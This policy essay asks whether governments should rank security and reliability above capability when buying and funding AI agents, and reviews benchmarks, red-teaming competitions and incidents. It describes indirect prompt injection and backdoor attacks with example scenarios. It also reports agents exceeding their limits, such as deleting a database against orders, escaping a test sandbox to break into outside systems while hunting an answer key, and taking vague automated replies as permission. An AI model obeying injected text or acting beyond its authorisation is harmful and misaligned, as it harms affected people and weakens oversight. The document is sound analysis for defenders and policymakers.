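# Whether governments should put security and reliability before capability when they buy and fund AI agents

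## AI agents, public purchasing and public research funding

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, so that it can take a series of actions (run code, send messages, change records) towards a goal with little human help. Governments buy agents to process forms, write software or handle supplies, and they also fund some of the research that shapes later agents. In either role, a government can favour agents that do more or agents that are dependable and hard to subvert. These aims often go together, but when they conflict, purchasing offices and research agencies have to choose between them.

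### What an agent is, and why its mistakes cost more

The nearest thing to an official US description of an AI agent comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. In a request for information in the Federal Register (2026), CAISI described an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding", the software that gives the model tools and lets it take a range of discretionary actions. The model may well be the same one used in a chatbot, but a chatbot sends the output to a person's screen, while scaffolding sends it to a mail server, a database or a payment system. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported that on 29 September President Trump made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's term for AI. CAISI's official NIST page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation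 and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

Chatbots get some human oversight automatically, because people have to read an answer to get any value from it, according to *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. An agent, by contrast, may take many steps before anyone checks its work. It also takes in material that nobody at the agency chose, such as web pages, attachments and the output of other agents. The paper distinguishes actions that staff can reverse, such as a draft email, from those they cannot, such as a transfer of funds or a deletion.

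Suppose a welfare office's chatbot wrongly tells a woman that her savings disqualify her from housing benefit. She may lose money if she believes it, but she can ask a clerk, and nothing in her file has changed. Now suppose the office uses an agent that reads applications, looks up income records, enters decisions and starts or stops payments. The same mistake now leaves her rent unpaid. The refusal goes into her record, where other offices will take it as fact, and the agent may make the same error on thousands of other files before anyone complains.

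The example is invented, and current official advice would rule the agent out. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the cyber security agencies of Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Deciding who gets housing benefit is a risky and sensitive task. One of the agencies' scenarios concerns an agent that manages procurement approvals and has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits its privileges, and uses them to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every step.

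### Capability, reliability and security

Capability is the range and difficulty of tasks an agent can complete at least some of the time. Reliability is how consistently and predictably it does what it was told, within the limits it was given, when nobody is attacking it. Security is how well the agent and the systems it interacts with resist attempts to misuse, hijack or corrupt them.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from a Princeton group, proposes a measure that clearly shows the gap between capability and reliability. It involves running each task several times, taking the success rate p, and computing (2p − 1)². The average over all tasks is the agent's "outcome consistency". Two agents might each have an average success rate of 50% on a hundred tasks. If the first always succeeds on fifty of them and always fails on the rest, p is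 1 or 0 for every task and the agent scores 1. If the second succeeds half the time on every task, p is always 0.5 and the agent scores 0. Both would get the same result on a benchmark that reports average success. An office could give the first agent its fifty tasks and leave the others to staff, but it would have to check every case the second agent handled.

Consistency is one of four dimensions that Rabanser and colleagues take from aviation, nuclear power and similar fields. Robustness is whether performance holds up when a tool times out, a date format changes or a user words the request differently. Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results. They define safety more narrowly than in everyday use, as 1 minus the product of the probability that the agent breaks a constraint and the expected severity of the consequences. They keep this number out of the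 overall score, which seems sensible, because an agent that breaks a rule in one task out of a hundred, with the worst possible severity each time, still gets 0.99. In an office with a million claims, that would mean ten thousand serious violations.

Rabanser and colleagues leave deliberate attacks, a central concern of security, out of their measurements. Neither security nor reliability guarantees the other. A technically secure system can still do harm through wrong outputs or unintended actions, as MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* notes. An agent that always follows instructions will also follow an attacker's if it cannot tell them from its operator's.

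The welfare office's agent can go wrong in at least three ways. One is that it may make a mistake without being attacked or exceeding its permissions, for instance by reading a monthly payslip as a weekly one and refusing the claim.

Someone may also hijack an agent. NIST defines agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, as an attack that plants malicious instructions in data the agent is likely to read. For example, a claimant could upload a document with invisible text that directs the agent to send the last hundred applicants' files to an outside address. A close precedent is "EchoLeak", a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that came to light in mid-2025. *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* (Mahmood, 2026) describes how an ordinary-looking business email carried text that made Copilot send private data to the attacker's servers. Antivirus software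 and firewalls did not help because the harmful part was plain prose.

The remaining case is an out-of-scope action, meaning a significant action that breaks the limits set for the agent and that nobody, whether operator or attacker, instructed. For example, an agent told to clear a backlog by Friday might find a supervisor's password in a shared folder and use it to approve claims that it was only supposed to prepare. In the US, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency formally defined this category on 16 October 2026, when they published practices for handling what they call an "SI control incident". (SI is the new official abbreviation for AI, and does not imply superhuman ability.) According to the National Law Review, the crucial word in the definition is "uninstructed", which excludes anything an agent does because of a planted prompt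 or a deliberately inserted backdoor.

In July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live production database although its user had explicitly forbidden it. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by the co-founder of the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 instances of unauthorised agent actions that four AI developers disclosed between July and October 2026. The outside systems affected included Services Australia's Medicare portal and US State Department forms. The co-founder's own tally, which no one else has confirmed, is above 80. The agents in the disclosed cases were in training or under evaluation, so those cases show what agents can do but give little indication of how often an agent in ordinary office use would do it.

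It can be hard to tell an error from an out-of-scope action. Mahmood describes an agent that began deleting the inbox of Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, and continued despite her attempts to stop it. He attributes this to a technical failure that made the agent "misunderstand or disregard" her instructions, but misunderstanding an instruction and disregarding it are different failures. Official categories also vary. An out-of-scope action is a reliability failure under the definitions above, since no attacker is involved, but CAISI's request for information lists harm from uncompromised models among security risks, alongside hijacking and backdoors. The cause matters more to a buyer than the label, because each cause needs a different remedy. An agent that reads payslips more accurately can still be hijacked by hidden text in a document, and filtering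 out hidden text will not keep an agent away from a password that someone left in a shared folder.

### How governments buy software and pay for research

A government purchase of software usually starts with a requirement, in which officials write down what the system has to do. They then publish a solicitation, which invites bids and explains how the agency will judge them. At the scoring stage, evaluators discard bids that fail a mandatory condition and compare the rest on quality and price. At the award, the agency signs a contract that sets out obligations and remedies. At renewal, some years later, it extends the contract, renegotiates it or goes back to the market. Renewal deserves more attention with agents than with payroll software, because a vendor may replace the underlying model halfway through the contract, and the test results from the scoring stage then apply to a product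 the agency no longer has.

US agencies often shorten the purchasing process by ordering from contracts that the General Services Administration (GSA) has already negotiated. NIST reports that CAISI has an agreement with the GSA to help evaluate AI during procurement for USAi, a GSA service that gives agencies access to AI models. Testing at that stage could affect many buyers at once.

Governments fund research in several ways. With a grant, scientists propose a project and an agency such as the National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for it, typically on the advice of other scientists. In an agency programme, officials pick a technical goal and contract with teams to reach it, as the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) usually does. With a prize, the sponsor pays only for a result, so entrants bear the cost of failure, but the sponsor has to be able to define success in advance.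 Governments also employ researchers in their own institutes, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), whose staff develop guidelines and evaluate companies' models under voluntary agreements.

### Three meanings of "prioritise"

Putting security and reliability "before" capability can mean three things when governments buy AI agents or fund research on them. It can mean setting a minimum requirement that a product must meet to be considered at all. The US federal government already has such a requirement for AI, though on another subject. Under the order summarised in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), agency heads may procure only language models that adhere to stated principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Putting security and reliability first can also mean giving them more weight in each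 bid's total score, or giving them a larger share of additional research money.

An example with invented figures shows how a minimum requirement and a scoring weight can lead to different choices. Agent A handles 90 of 100 test claims correctly and has an attack success rate of 20%, meaning that 20 of 100 attacks make it do what the attacker wants. Agent B handles 75 claims correctly and has an attack success rate of 5%. A requirement that the rate be at most 10% excludes A, however well it handles claims. With a scoring weight, A's better claims handling can make up for its weaker security. Suppose the security score is 100 minus the attack success rate, and the number of claims handled correctly makes up the rest of the total. If security counts for 30%, A wins by 87 points to 81. At 60%, B wins by 87 to 84, and at 50% they tie.

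Research funding is a separate decision about where additional money should go. A government that spends nine-tenths of its AI research budget on capability still prioritises security in this sense if it spends most of the next $10 million on security.

An official who runs a disability benefit could reasonably accept one of these policies and reject the others. She wants a minimum requirement for any agent that can release payments, because a single successful attack might divert thousands of them. She doesn't want to give security and reliability more weight when comparing bids, because among the agents that meet the requirement she prefers the one that processes the most claims. She also opposes extra research money because she expects, perhaps wrongly, that vendors will pay for the research themselves in order to meet the requirement.

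### The argument in six premises

Mahmood argues for public action in a May 2026 paper published by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by veterans of the first Trump administration. He favours agents, and argues that companies and agencies are adopting them too slowly because they do not trust them. He wants the Department of War to make security standards a condition of its AI contracts, and Congress to give DARPA and the NSF dedicated research funding on the order of tens of millions of dollars a year, with prizes as well as grants. His "reliability research" includes defence against attacks, so it covers both reliability and security as defined above.

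The wider argument, that governments should put security and reliability first when they buy and fund agents, needs six premises:

1. Security and reliability do not simply arrive with capability.
2. The market undersupplies them.
3. Public research money can supply what is missing.
4. Government purchasing can move vendors.
5. Officials can write requirements for security and reliability and check whether a product meets them.
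6. The gain is worth the capability forgone.

Mahmood asserts that a market failure leads private firms to do too little research on reliability. He considers breakthroughs in reliability public goods, because one user can benefit from them without leaving less for others and they are hard to withhold from people who did not pay.

Not every policy depends on all of these premises. If purchasing had no effect on what vendors build, a minimum requirement could still keep a particular office from buying an agent that gives away the office's files, provided that some agent on the market passes. If nobody could yet write a requirement that a tester can check, the case for minimum requirements would be much weaker, but the case for research might be stronger, since research can produce better tests. The first premise matters to all three policies, because if security and reliability improve along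 with capability anyway, a government could get them by waiting a year or two and buying the newer model.

Unlike someone who would accept a weaker agent to get a safer one, Mahmood thinks there is little to give up, because he expects better security to bring faster adoption. Hayum and colleagues likewise write that the barrier to the economic value of agents is increasingly "not capability but security". Both views are informed judgements rather than measurements. In January 2026, CAISI asked the public to what extent security problems were holding back the use of agents, which suggests that the government did not have a good figure of its own. Even if both are right about adoption in general, a requirement strict enough to exclude the most capable agent would leave an office that wanted it with a weaker one, at least until the vendor met the requirement or a competitor offered an equally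 capable agent that did.

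## Whether agents become more reliable as they become more capable

The most direct test of this question comes from the Princeton group behind the consistency score described above. In the final version of their paper, Rabanser and colleagues evaluated 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, dating from early 2024 to mid-2026. Over that period accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, but reliability rose moderately on one and hardly at all on the other.

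### What the Princeton group measured

In the first benchmark, τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline. It talks to simulated customers and can issue refunds, change bookings and cancel flights. The group kept only 26 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks, because other researchers had found errors in the rest. The second, GAIA, is more open-ended. Its 165 questions require the agent to browse the web, handle files and reason over several steps.

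Each agent attempted every task five times. To test robustness, the researchers also reran the tasks with failing tools, altered data formats, and requests reworded with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. A separate language model checked the transcripts for broken rules, such as refunding a customer more than they had paid.

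Consistency combines the outcome score with measures of whether the agent takes similar steps and uses a similar amount of computing on each attempt. An agent that approves the same refund on three attempts out of five gets an outcome score of only 0.04 for that task. The group gave CAISI a public-sector example in Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). Ten journalists asked New York City's official chatbot the same question and got different, incorrect answers.

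Robustness is accuracy under the altered conditions divided by accuracy under normal ones, capped at 1. If an agent's accuracy drops from 80% to 60% when users reword their requests, its robustness to rewording is 0.75.

Predictability has two components, calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. An agent that gets 80% of claims right and reports 80% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but an office can't use that confidence to decide which claims to send to a clerk. That requires discrimination, which is the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. A discrimination score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The overall predictability score reflects both components and equals 1 minus the average squared gap between the agent's confidence and the result, where a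 success counts as 1 and a failure as 0.

The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness, without the safety measure.

### How far reliability lagged

On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public results page, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% across the 15 agents, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Two of its entries, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, allow a comparison between an OpenAI model and a later one on the same tasks.

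| Measure on τ-bench | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Consistency | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Predictability | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Tasks without a violation | 94.9% | 93.6% |

From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, accuracy rose by 19 points and reliability by 0.08, but reliability started much closer to its maximum. GPT-5.5 eliminated about 48% of GPT-5.2's failures and closed about 42% of its gap to a perfect reliability score, so the two gains are similar relative to the room for improvement.

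However, some of the reliability gain in the table is probably the accuracy gain counted a second time. Predictability accounts for more than 60% of the reliability gain, and an agent that always claims full confidence gets a predictability score exactly equal to its accuracy. An overconfident agent's score therefore rises as it gets more tasks right, even if it gets no better at recognizing its own limits. Rabanser and colleagues found severe overconfidence in every agent on τ-bench.

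On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than the models they replaced but no more reliable, so the gap between gains in accuracy and gains in reliability remains on any scale. Researchers at Princeton University gave GPT-5.5 a consistency score of 0.61 on GAIA, against 0.84 on τ-bench. They explain the difference by saying that customer service tasks allow only a narrow set of valid actions, whereas on the open web an agent that reads a reworded question slightly differently may start an entirely different search. An office should therefore expect more consistent results from an agent that applies fixed rules to standard forms than from one that investigates fraud.

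A high consistency score can also be misleading, because an agent that fails every time is consistent. The tracker's weakest agent, at 16.7% accuracy, has an outcome consistency of 0.80. An agent at 50.3% accuracy scores 0.55, and the most accurate one scores 0.85. An agent that improves from low to middling accuracy may well become less consistent, even though it now succeeds more often.

Discrimination, meaning whether an agent is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, is a bigger worry for a buyer. The best score on the tracker is 0.75, but the most accurate agent scores 0.54, barely above guessing. Reviewing only the claims that agent is unsure about would therefore do little to make it safe to use.

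In the first version of the study, a mistake in the formula gave a consistency of zero to every task with mixed results, and some agents could reach the GAIA answers through stored files or online copies. The group corrected both problems and found the same general trend. The results still rest on two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each. The researchers set the models' "temperature", which controls the randomness of their answers, to zero where they could, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than these figures suggest. None of the models belongs to OpenAI's GPT-6 generation.

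### Many cases and long tasks

A success rate that sounds high for one run can be poor for a day's work. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time will complete eight independent runs without a failure only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). To complete all eight 90% of the time, it would need a 98.7% success rate per run.

Eight runs of the same claim may not be independent. Suppose an agent always succeeds on nine kinds of claim and always fails on a tenth, and all ten are equally common. If the office picks one claim at random and runs it eight times, there is a 90% chance that all eight runs succeed. But an office rarely processes the same claim eight times, and the chance of succeeding on eight different claims drawn at random is still 43%. This agent is nevertheless a better purchase than one that fails unpredictably, because staff can take over the tenth kind of claim.

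In its submission to CAISI, the Princeton group estimated that autonomous work in critical infrastructure and similar domains will probably require success rates between 99.9% and 99.999%, and wrote that no current agent comes close. For an office that makes a million decisions a year, a 90% success rate means 100,000 errors, 99.9% means 1,000 and 99.999% means 10. The group accepted that agents might reach those levels within a few years if recent progress continued in a straight line, but considered this implausible without targeted research because the last percentage points of failure are the hardest to remove. That is an engineering judgement rather than a measurement. A benefits office with a working appeals process could accept a lower success rate than a power grid operator could.

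Long tasks raise the same difficulty, since each additional step is another chance to fail. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures this with time horizons. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on each task, records how long the task takes human experts, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

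METR's May 2026 tracker update put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The model's 80% horizon is only 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to a second-hand source, Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*.

A simple model helps to interpret the gap. Assume that the agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, whatever the task. If λ is the rate of such mistakes, the chance of finishing a task of length t is e^(−λt), and the horizon at success rate p is −ln(p)/λ. The rate cancels when one horizon is divided by another:

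- the 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, of the 50% horizon;
- the 99% horizon is ln(0.99)/ln(0.5), or 0.0145, of the 50% horizon.

With a constant failure rate, a 50% horizon of 16 hours implies an 80% horizon of a little over 5 hours and a 99% horizon of 14 minutes. The measured 80% horizon of about 3 hours is at most 0.19 of the 50% horizon, well below the 0.32 that a constant failure rate implies. So Mythos Preview did worse on shorter tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. One likely reason is that the agent fails some half-hour tasks for reasons unrelated to their length. A curve of METR's type drawn through the two reported points would put the 99% horizon at about 4 minutes, though that extrapolates a long way from either point.

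The ratio is uncertain. METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. In a technical note on its statistical model, METR (2026) reported that most reasonable changes to the model lower recent 50% horizons and often raise the 80% horizons. Such changes would bring the ratio closer to 0.32, while a true 50% horizon above 16 hours would move it further away. But the choice of curve makes little difference to a buyer who needs 99% reliability. On either curve, an agent that can do two days' work half the time reaches 99% only on jobs that take a person a few minutes.

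### Actions outside the limits

In the failures described so far, the agent did not complete its task. An agent can also complete its task by breaking the limits set for it, and this happened several times on live systems in 2026.

The largest incident came in July, during an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model got out of a sealed environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Route Fifty's *The great AI escape(s)*, a commentary for state and local government, says the agents were looking for the test's answer key. METR investigated independently and concluded in August that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. It found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic then searched 141,000 of its own evaluation runs and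 found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. In September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed public and non-public files, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

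How often this happens depends heavily on what one counts. Anthropic's three cases amount to one in 47,000 runs, but many of those runs presumably gave the agent no way to reach an outside system. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looked for any out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action in its cybersecurity evaluations. Every model it tested sometimes attempted one, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

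A week after publishing that result, AISI had an incident of its own. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reported that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge on 28 July. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Its researchers traced them to "a few connected behaviors" rather than 19 separate failures, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). According to OpenAI, the task named the networks that the agents could attack, but nobody had told them explicitly what they were allowed to do with their open internet access, and AISI called this omission a possible contributing cause.

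A later AISI experiment comes closest to comparing model generations. The institute placed three OpenAI models in simulations where they could attack software outside the scope of their assignment. GPT-5.5 completed such an attack in none of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack. Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

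These percentages cannot be used to predict what an agent will do in a benefits office. AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity, and the model may have behaved differently because it had spotted signs of a simulation. The assignments were also security tests, in which breaking into systems is part of the job. Completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, so GPT-5.5's zero may partly reflect a lack of skill. That is a reason for more caution with stronger models, because a limit that held only because agents lacked the skill to get past it will stop holding once they have that skill.

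OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both results could be right if Astra breaks fewer rules in general but more in one kind of situation. OpenAI's result comes from its own tests, and a 9 September revision of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

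### The case for waiting

Real gains in reliability support the case for waiting for better models. On the Princeton tracker, the weakest agent completed 67% of its tasks without a violation, and the most accurate one completed 99%. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Time horizons are also growing, and a longer 50% horizon, the length of task an agent completes half the time, should bring longer horizons at higher success rates. If the failure rate is constant throughout a task, an agent with a one-hour 50% horizon is 99% reliable only on tasks of up to 52 seconds. With a 16-hour horizon, the limit rises to 14 minutes, which is enough for a ten-minute check of a claimant's income records.

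The best single example of reliability rising with capability is from December 2026. It involved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated company network, which has no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to take control of the network on every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 out of 11 and 12 out of 12. GPT-6.2 Astra was also faster, with a median run of 15.4 hours against 42.6 for GPT-6 Astra.

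This result also calls for caution, because a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, no human defenders were on duty, and twelve successes in twelve attempts are compatible with a true success rate slightly below 80%. Even so, from one model generation to the next, models went from never completing the task to completing it always or almost always.

Rabanser and colleagues anticipated the argument that sufficiently capable models will be reliable. They accept that an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent, but they call the argument "practically vacuous" because current models are far from that point on realistic work and researchers keep designing harder benchmarks. Zero Energy suggests that they dismiss the argument too quickly for any one fixed task, on which an agent can suddenly stop failing. Their reply is more persuasive for a whole office,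 where managers will probably give a stronger agent longer jobs and wider access, which would keep it working near the edge of what it can do.

GPT-6 Astra completed AISI's hardest test every time, but in the supply-chain simulations it overstepped its assignment more often than the two older models. The evidence that agents reach their goals more reliably as they become more capable is much stronger than the evidence that they stay within limits more reliably. A welfare office that waits a year for its agent can reasonably expect fewer misread payslips, but it has much weaker grounds for expecting the agent to flag the payslips it does misread or to leave a supervisor's password alone.

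## Whether agents become harder to attack as they become more capable

An agent's accidental mistakes, such as misreading a payslip, occur more or less at random across cases. But an attacker looks for a document that makes the agent fail and then sends it again. An agent can therefore make fewer accidental mistakes and still be just as easy to attack, so the first premise needs a separate test for security.

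### Three ways in

A language model takes in everything as a single stream of text, including the operator's rules, the clerk's request and a claimant's letter. Developers put markers between the parts, but the model has only learned from examples to give the operator's instructions priority, and nothing forces it to. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as a basic weakness of current models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that hijacking is particularly hard to defend against because the harmful text is in outside content that neither the user nor the developer controls. A benefits office can't keep such content out because it has to read what claimants send.

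An attacker can hijack an agent just by putting text in front of it, without any access to the agent itself. An attacker with access to the vendor's supply chain could also corrupt the training data. A few planted examples may teach the model a backdoor, so that it behaves normally until it meets a trigger, such as a particular phrase on a form. The office's acceptance tests will miss the backdoor unless they contain the trigger. The attacker could instead compromise a tool or add-on the agent relies on, as in the five governments' scenario of the procurement agent. The tool can then feed the agent false records or misuse its permissions. A more capable agent might notice that a forged bank record contradicts a payslip. It is harder to see how capability would help against a backdoor, because the backdoor is part of the model itself.

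### What 464 attackers achieved

In late 2025 the security company Gray Swan AI ran a three-week public competition to hijack AI agents, together with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, competing for $40,000 in prizes.

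In each scenario, the agent had an ordinary job and the participant wrote one piece of what it would read. In one, the agent sorted a user's email, and the participant had to write a marketing message that made the agent mark an email about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no hint of it in its final answer.

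Every model failed at least once, and 8,648 attempts succeeded in total. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scored scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Attempts to hijack agents succeeded more often when the agents used tools such as email or payment systems (4.8%) than when they wrote code (2.5%).

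These rates are lower because they count only harmful actions that were also concealed. The rate of harmful actions, hidden or not, was about 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and between 1% and 3% for highly resistant models such as Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. An office where nobody reads the agent's summaries should use these higher figures.

Other features of the competition made attacks easier than they would be in practice. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, and the organisers asked vendors to switch off the filters that normally surround a model. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. Anthropic proposed the competition and its model did best, but participants did not know which model they were attacking.

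The 13 models also date from 2025, and their developers have since released successors. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan repeated the competition several times up to August 2026 and then opened a bounty for hijacking agents in the form vendors ship.

### Why a low success rate is not enough

If each attack attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a 1% success rate, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The chance is 39% at Opus 4.5's rate of 0.5%, and success is practically certain at 8.5%. Keeping the chance below 1% over 100 attempts would require a rate of about 0.01%, one-fiftieth of the lowest rate in the competition.

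In practice, attempts are not independent, which can help either the attacker or the office. An average success rate of 1% might mean 10% on one kind of task and zero on nine others. An attacker who makes all 100 attempts on one kind chosen at random will succeed at least once only about 10% of the time. Spreading the attempts evenly across all ten kinds raises that to 65%, and an attacker who already knows which kind is vulnerable will almost always succeed. Staff can still take over the kind of task that an agent fails, but with attacks, the office has to identify it before the attacker does.

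A successful attack can also be reused. When the organisers reran successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. So a 1% success rate mostly measures how hard it is to find an attack that works. Once a fraudster has one, he can attach it to every claim he files, and it may work half the time. He can also practise on other models. The 44 collected attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against each of the other models, though attacks that had beaten the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest.

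### Whether capability predicts resistance

Many AI safety tests mostly measure general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) scored the capability of 26 chat models by combining their results on twelve ordinary benchmarks, weighted to best capture how the models differed. The models' rankings on about half the safety benchmarks closely followed their capability ranking. One of these benchmarks was the Brier score, the squared gap between confidence and result, which the Princeton group also uses to measure predictability. Its correlation with accuracy was 95.5%, compared with only 20% for a purer measure of calibration.

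More capable models did better on older benchmarks of resistance to attack, which use altered wording or deliberately tricky questions. The correlations between capability and resistance on these benchmarks ranged from 46% to 82%. On jailbreaks, in which users try to talk a model into giving forbidden answers, the correlations ranged from −28% to −43%, so the more capable models of 2024 were, if anything, easier to jailbreak.

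A jailbreak comes from the user and a hijacking from a third party, so those figures do not establish how hijacking relates to capability. The competition offers more direct evidence. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and found a correlation of −0.31. Ren and colleagues count correlations below 40% as low. More capable models were slightly harder to hijack, but not to a statistically significant degree (p = 0.3). With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.74 and +0.29, so the data are consistent with a strong protective effect or none at all.

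Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training recipe affect its resistance to attack more than its raw capability does. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both score around 85% on GPQA Diamond, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Among Anthropic's models, the attack success rate did fall as capability rose, from 1.3% for the smallest model to 0.5% for the largest.

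In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 fixed attacks against each of five models in simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks.

| Model | Tasks completed when not attacked | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 24.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 36.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 0.0% |

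Fable 5 completed fewer tasks than its ability would suggest because it refused many harmless ones. The weakest model resisted attacks almost as well as the two strongest, probably because a model also needs some competence to carry out an attacker's instructions. An office that replaces a very weak agent with a moderately capable one may therefore become easier to attack.

The zero success rate against GPT-5.5 is encouraging, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that it does not show the model is immune, because the attacks were fixed in advance and a determined attacker would adapt. The result is also statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4%. At that rate, 100 independent attempts would have a one-in-three chance of at least one success.

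Newer models do better in comparisons between generations. When Gray Swan replayed its collected attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. But both capability and safety training change between generations, so these comparisons can't show which caused the improvement. Varying how long the same model reasons is more informative. *CAVEAT* (2026) measures how often a shopping agent still makes the best purchase when the shop is set up to steer it elsewhere. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 51.7% of the time at low reasoning effort and 90.0% at high effort. GPT-5.5 levelled off at about 50%, and GPT-5 hardly ever managed it at low effort. This steering is milder than hijacking, but the result suggests that longer reasoning can help agents resist some manipulation.

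*AgentPerturb* (2026) found, by contrast, that more capable models lost slightly less performance when researchers disturbed their interactions, but the link across the ten models tested was weak and not statistically significant. On one benchmark, two DeepSeek models one point apart on a capability index differed more than tenfold in how much performance they lost.

On this evidence, resistance to hijacking does not simply rise with capability. It has improved a good deal in some developers' newer models, so an office that waits may well get a more resistant agent. But the office should check the attack results for that specific model, not its general ranking.

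### Training the model to resist

Developers can train a model to give more weight to its operator's instructions than to text it finds in a document. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, this reduces hijacking without eliminating it. The competition included SecAlign-70B, a Meta model trained specifically to ignore instructions in data. It was one of the openly downloadable models, which Dziemian and colleagues found were generally easier to hijack than the Claude and GPT models.

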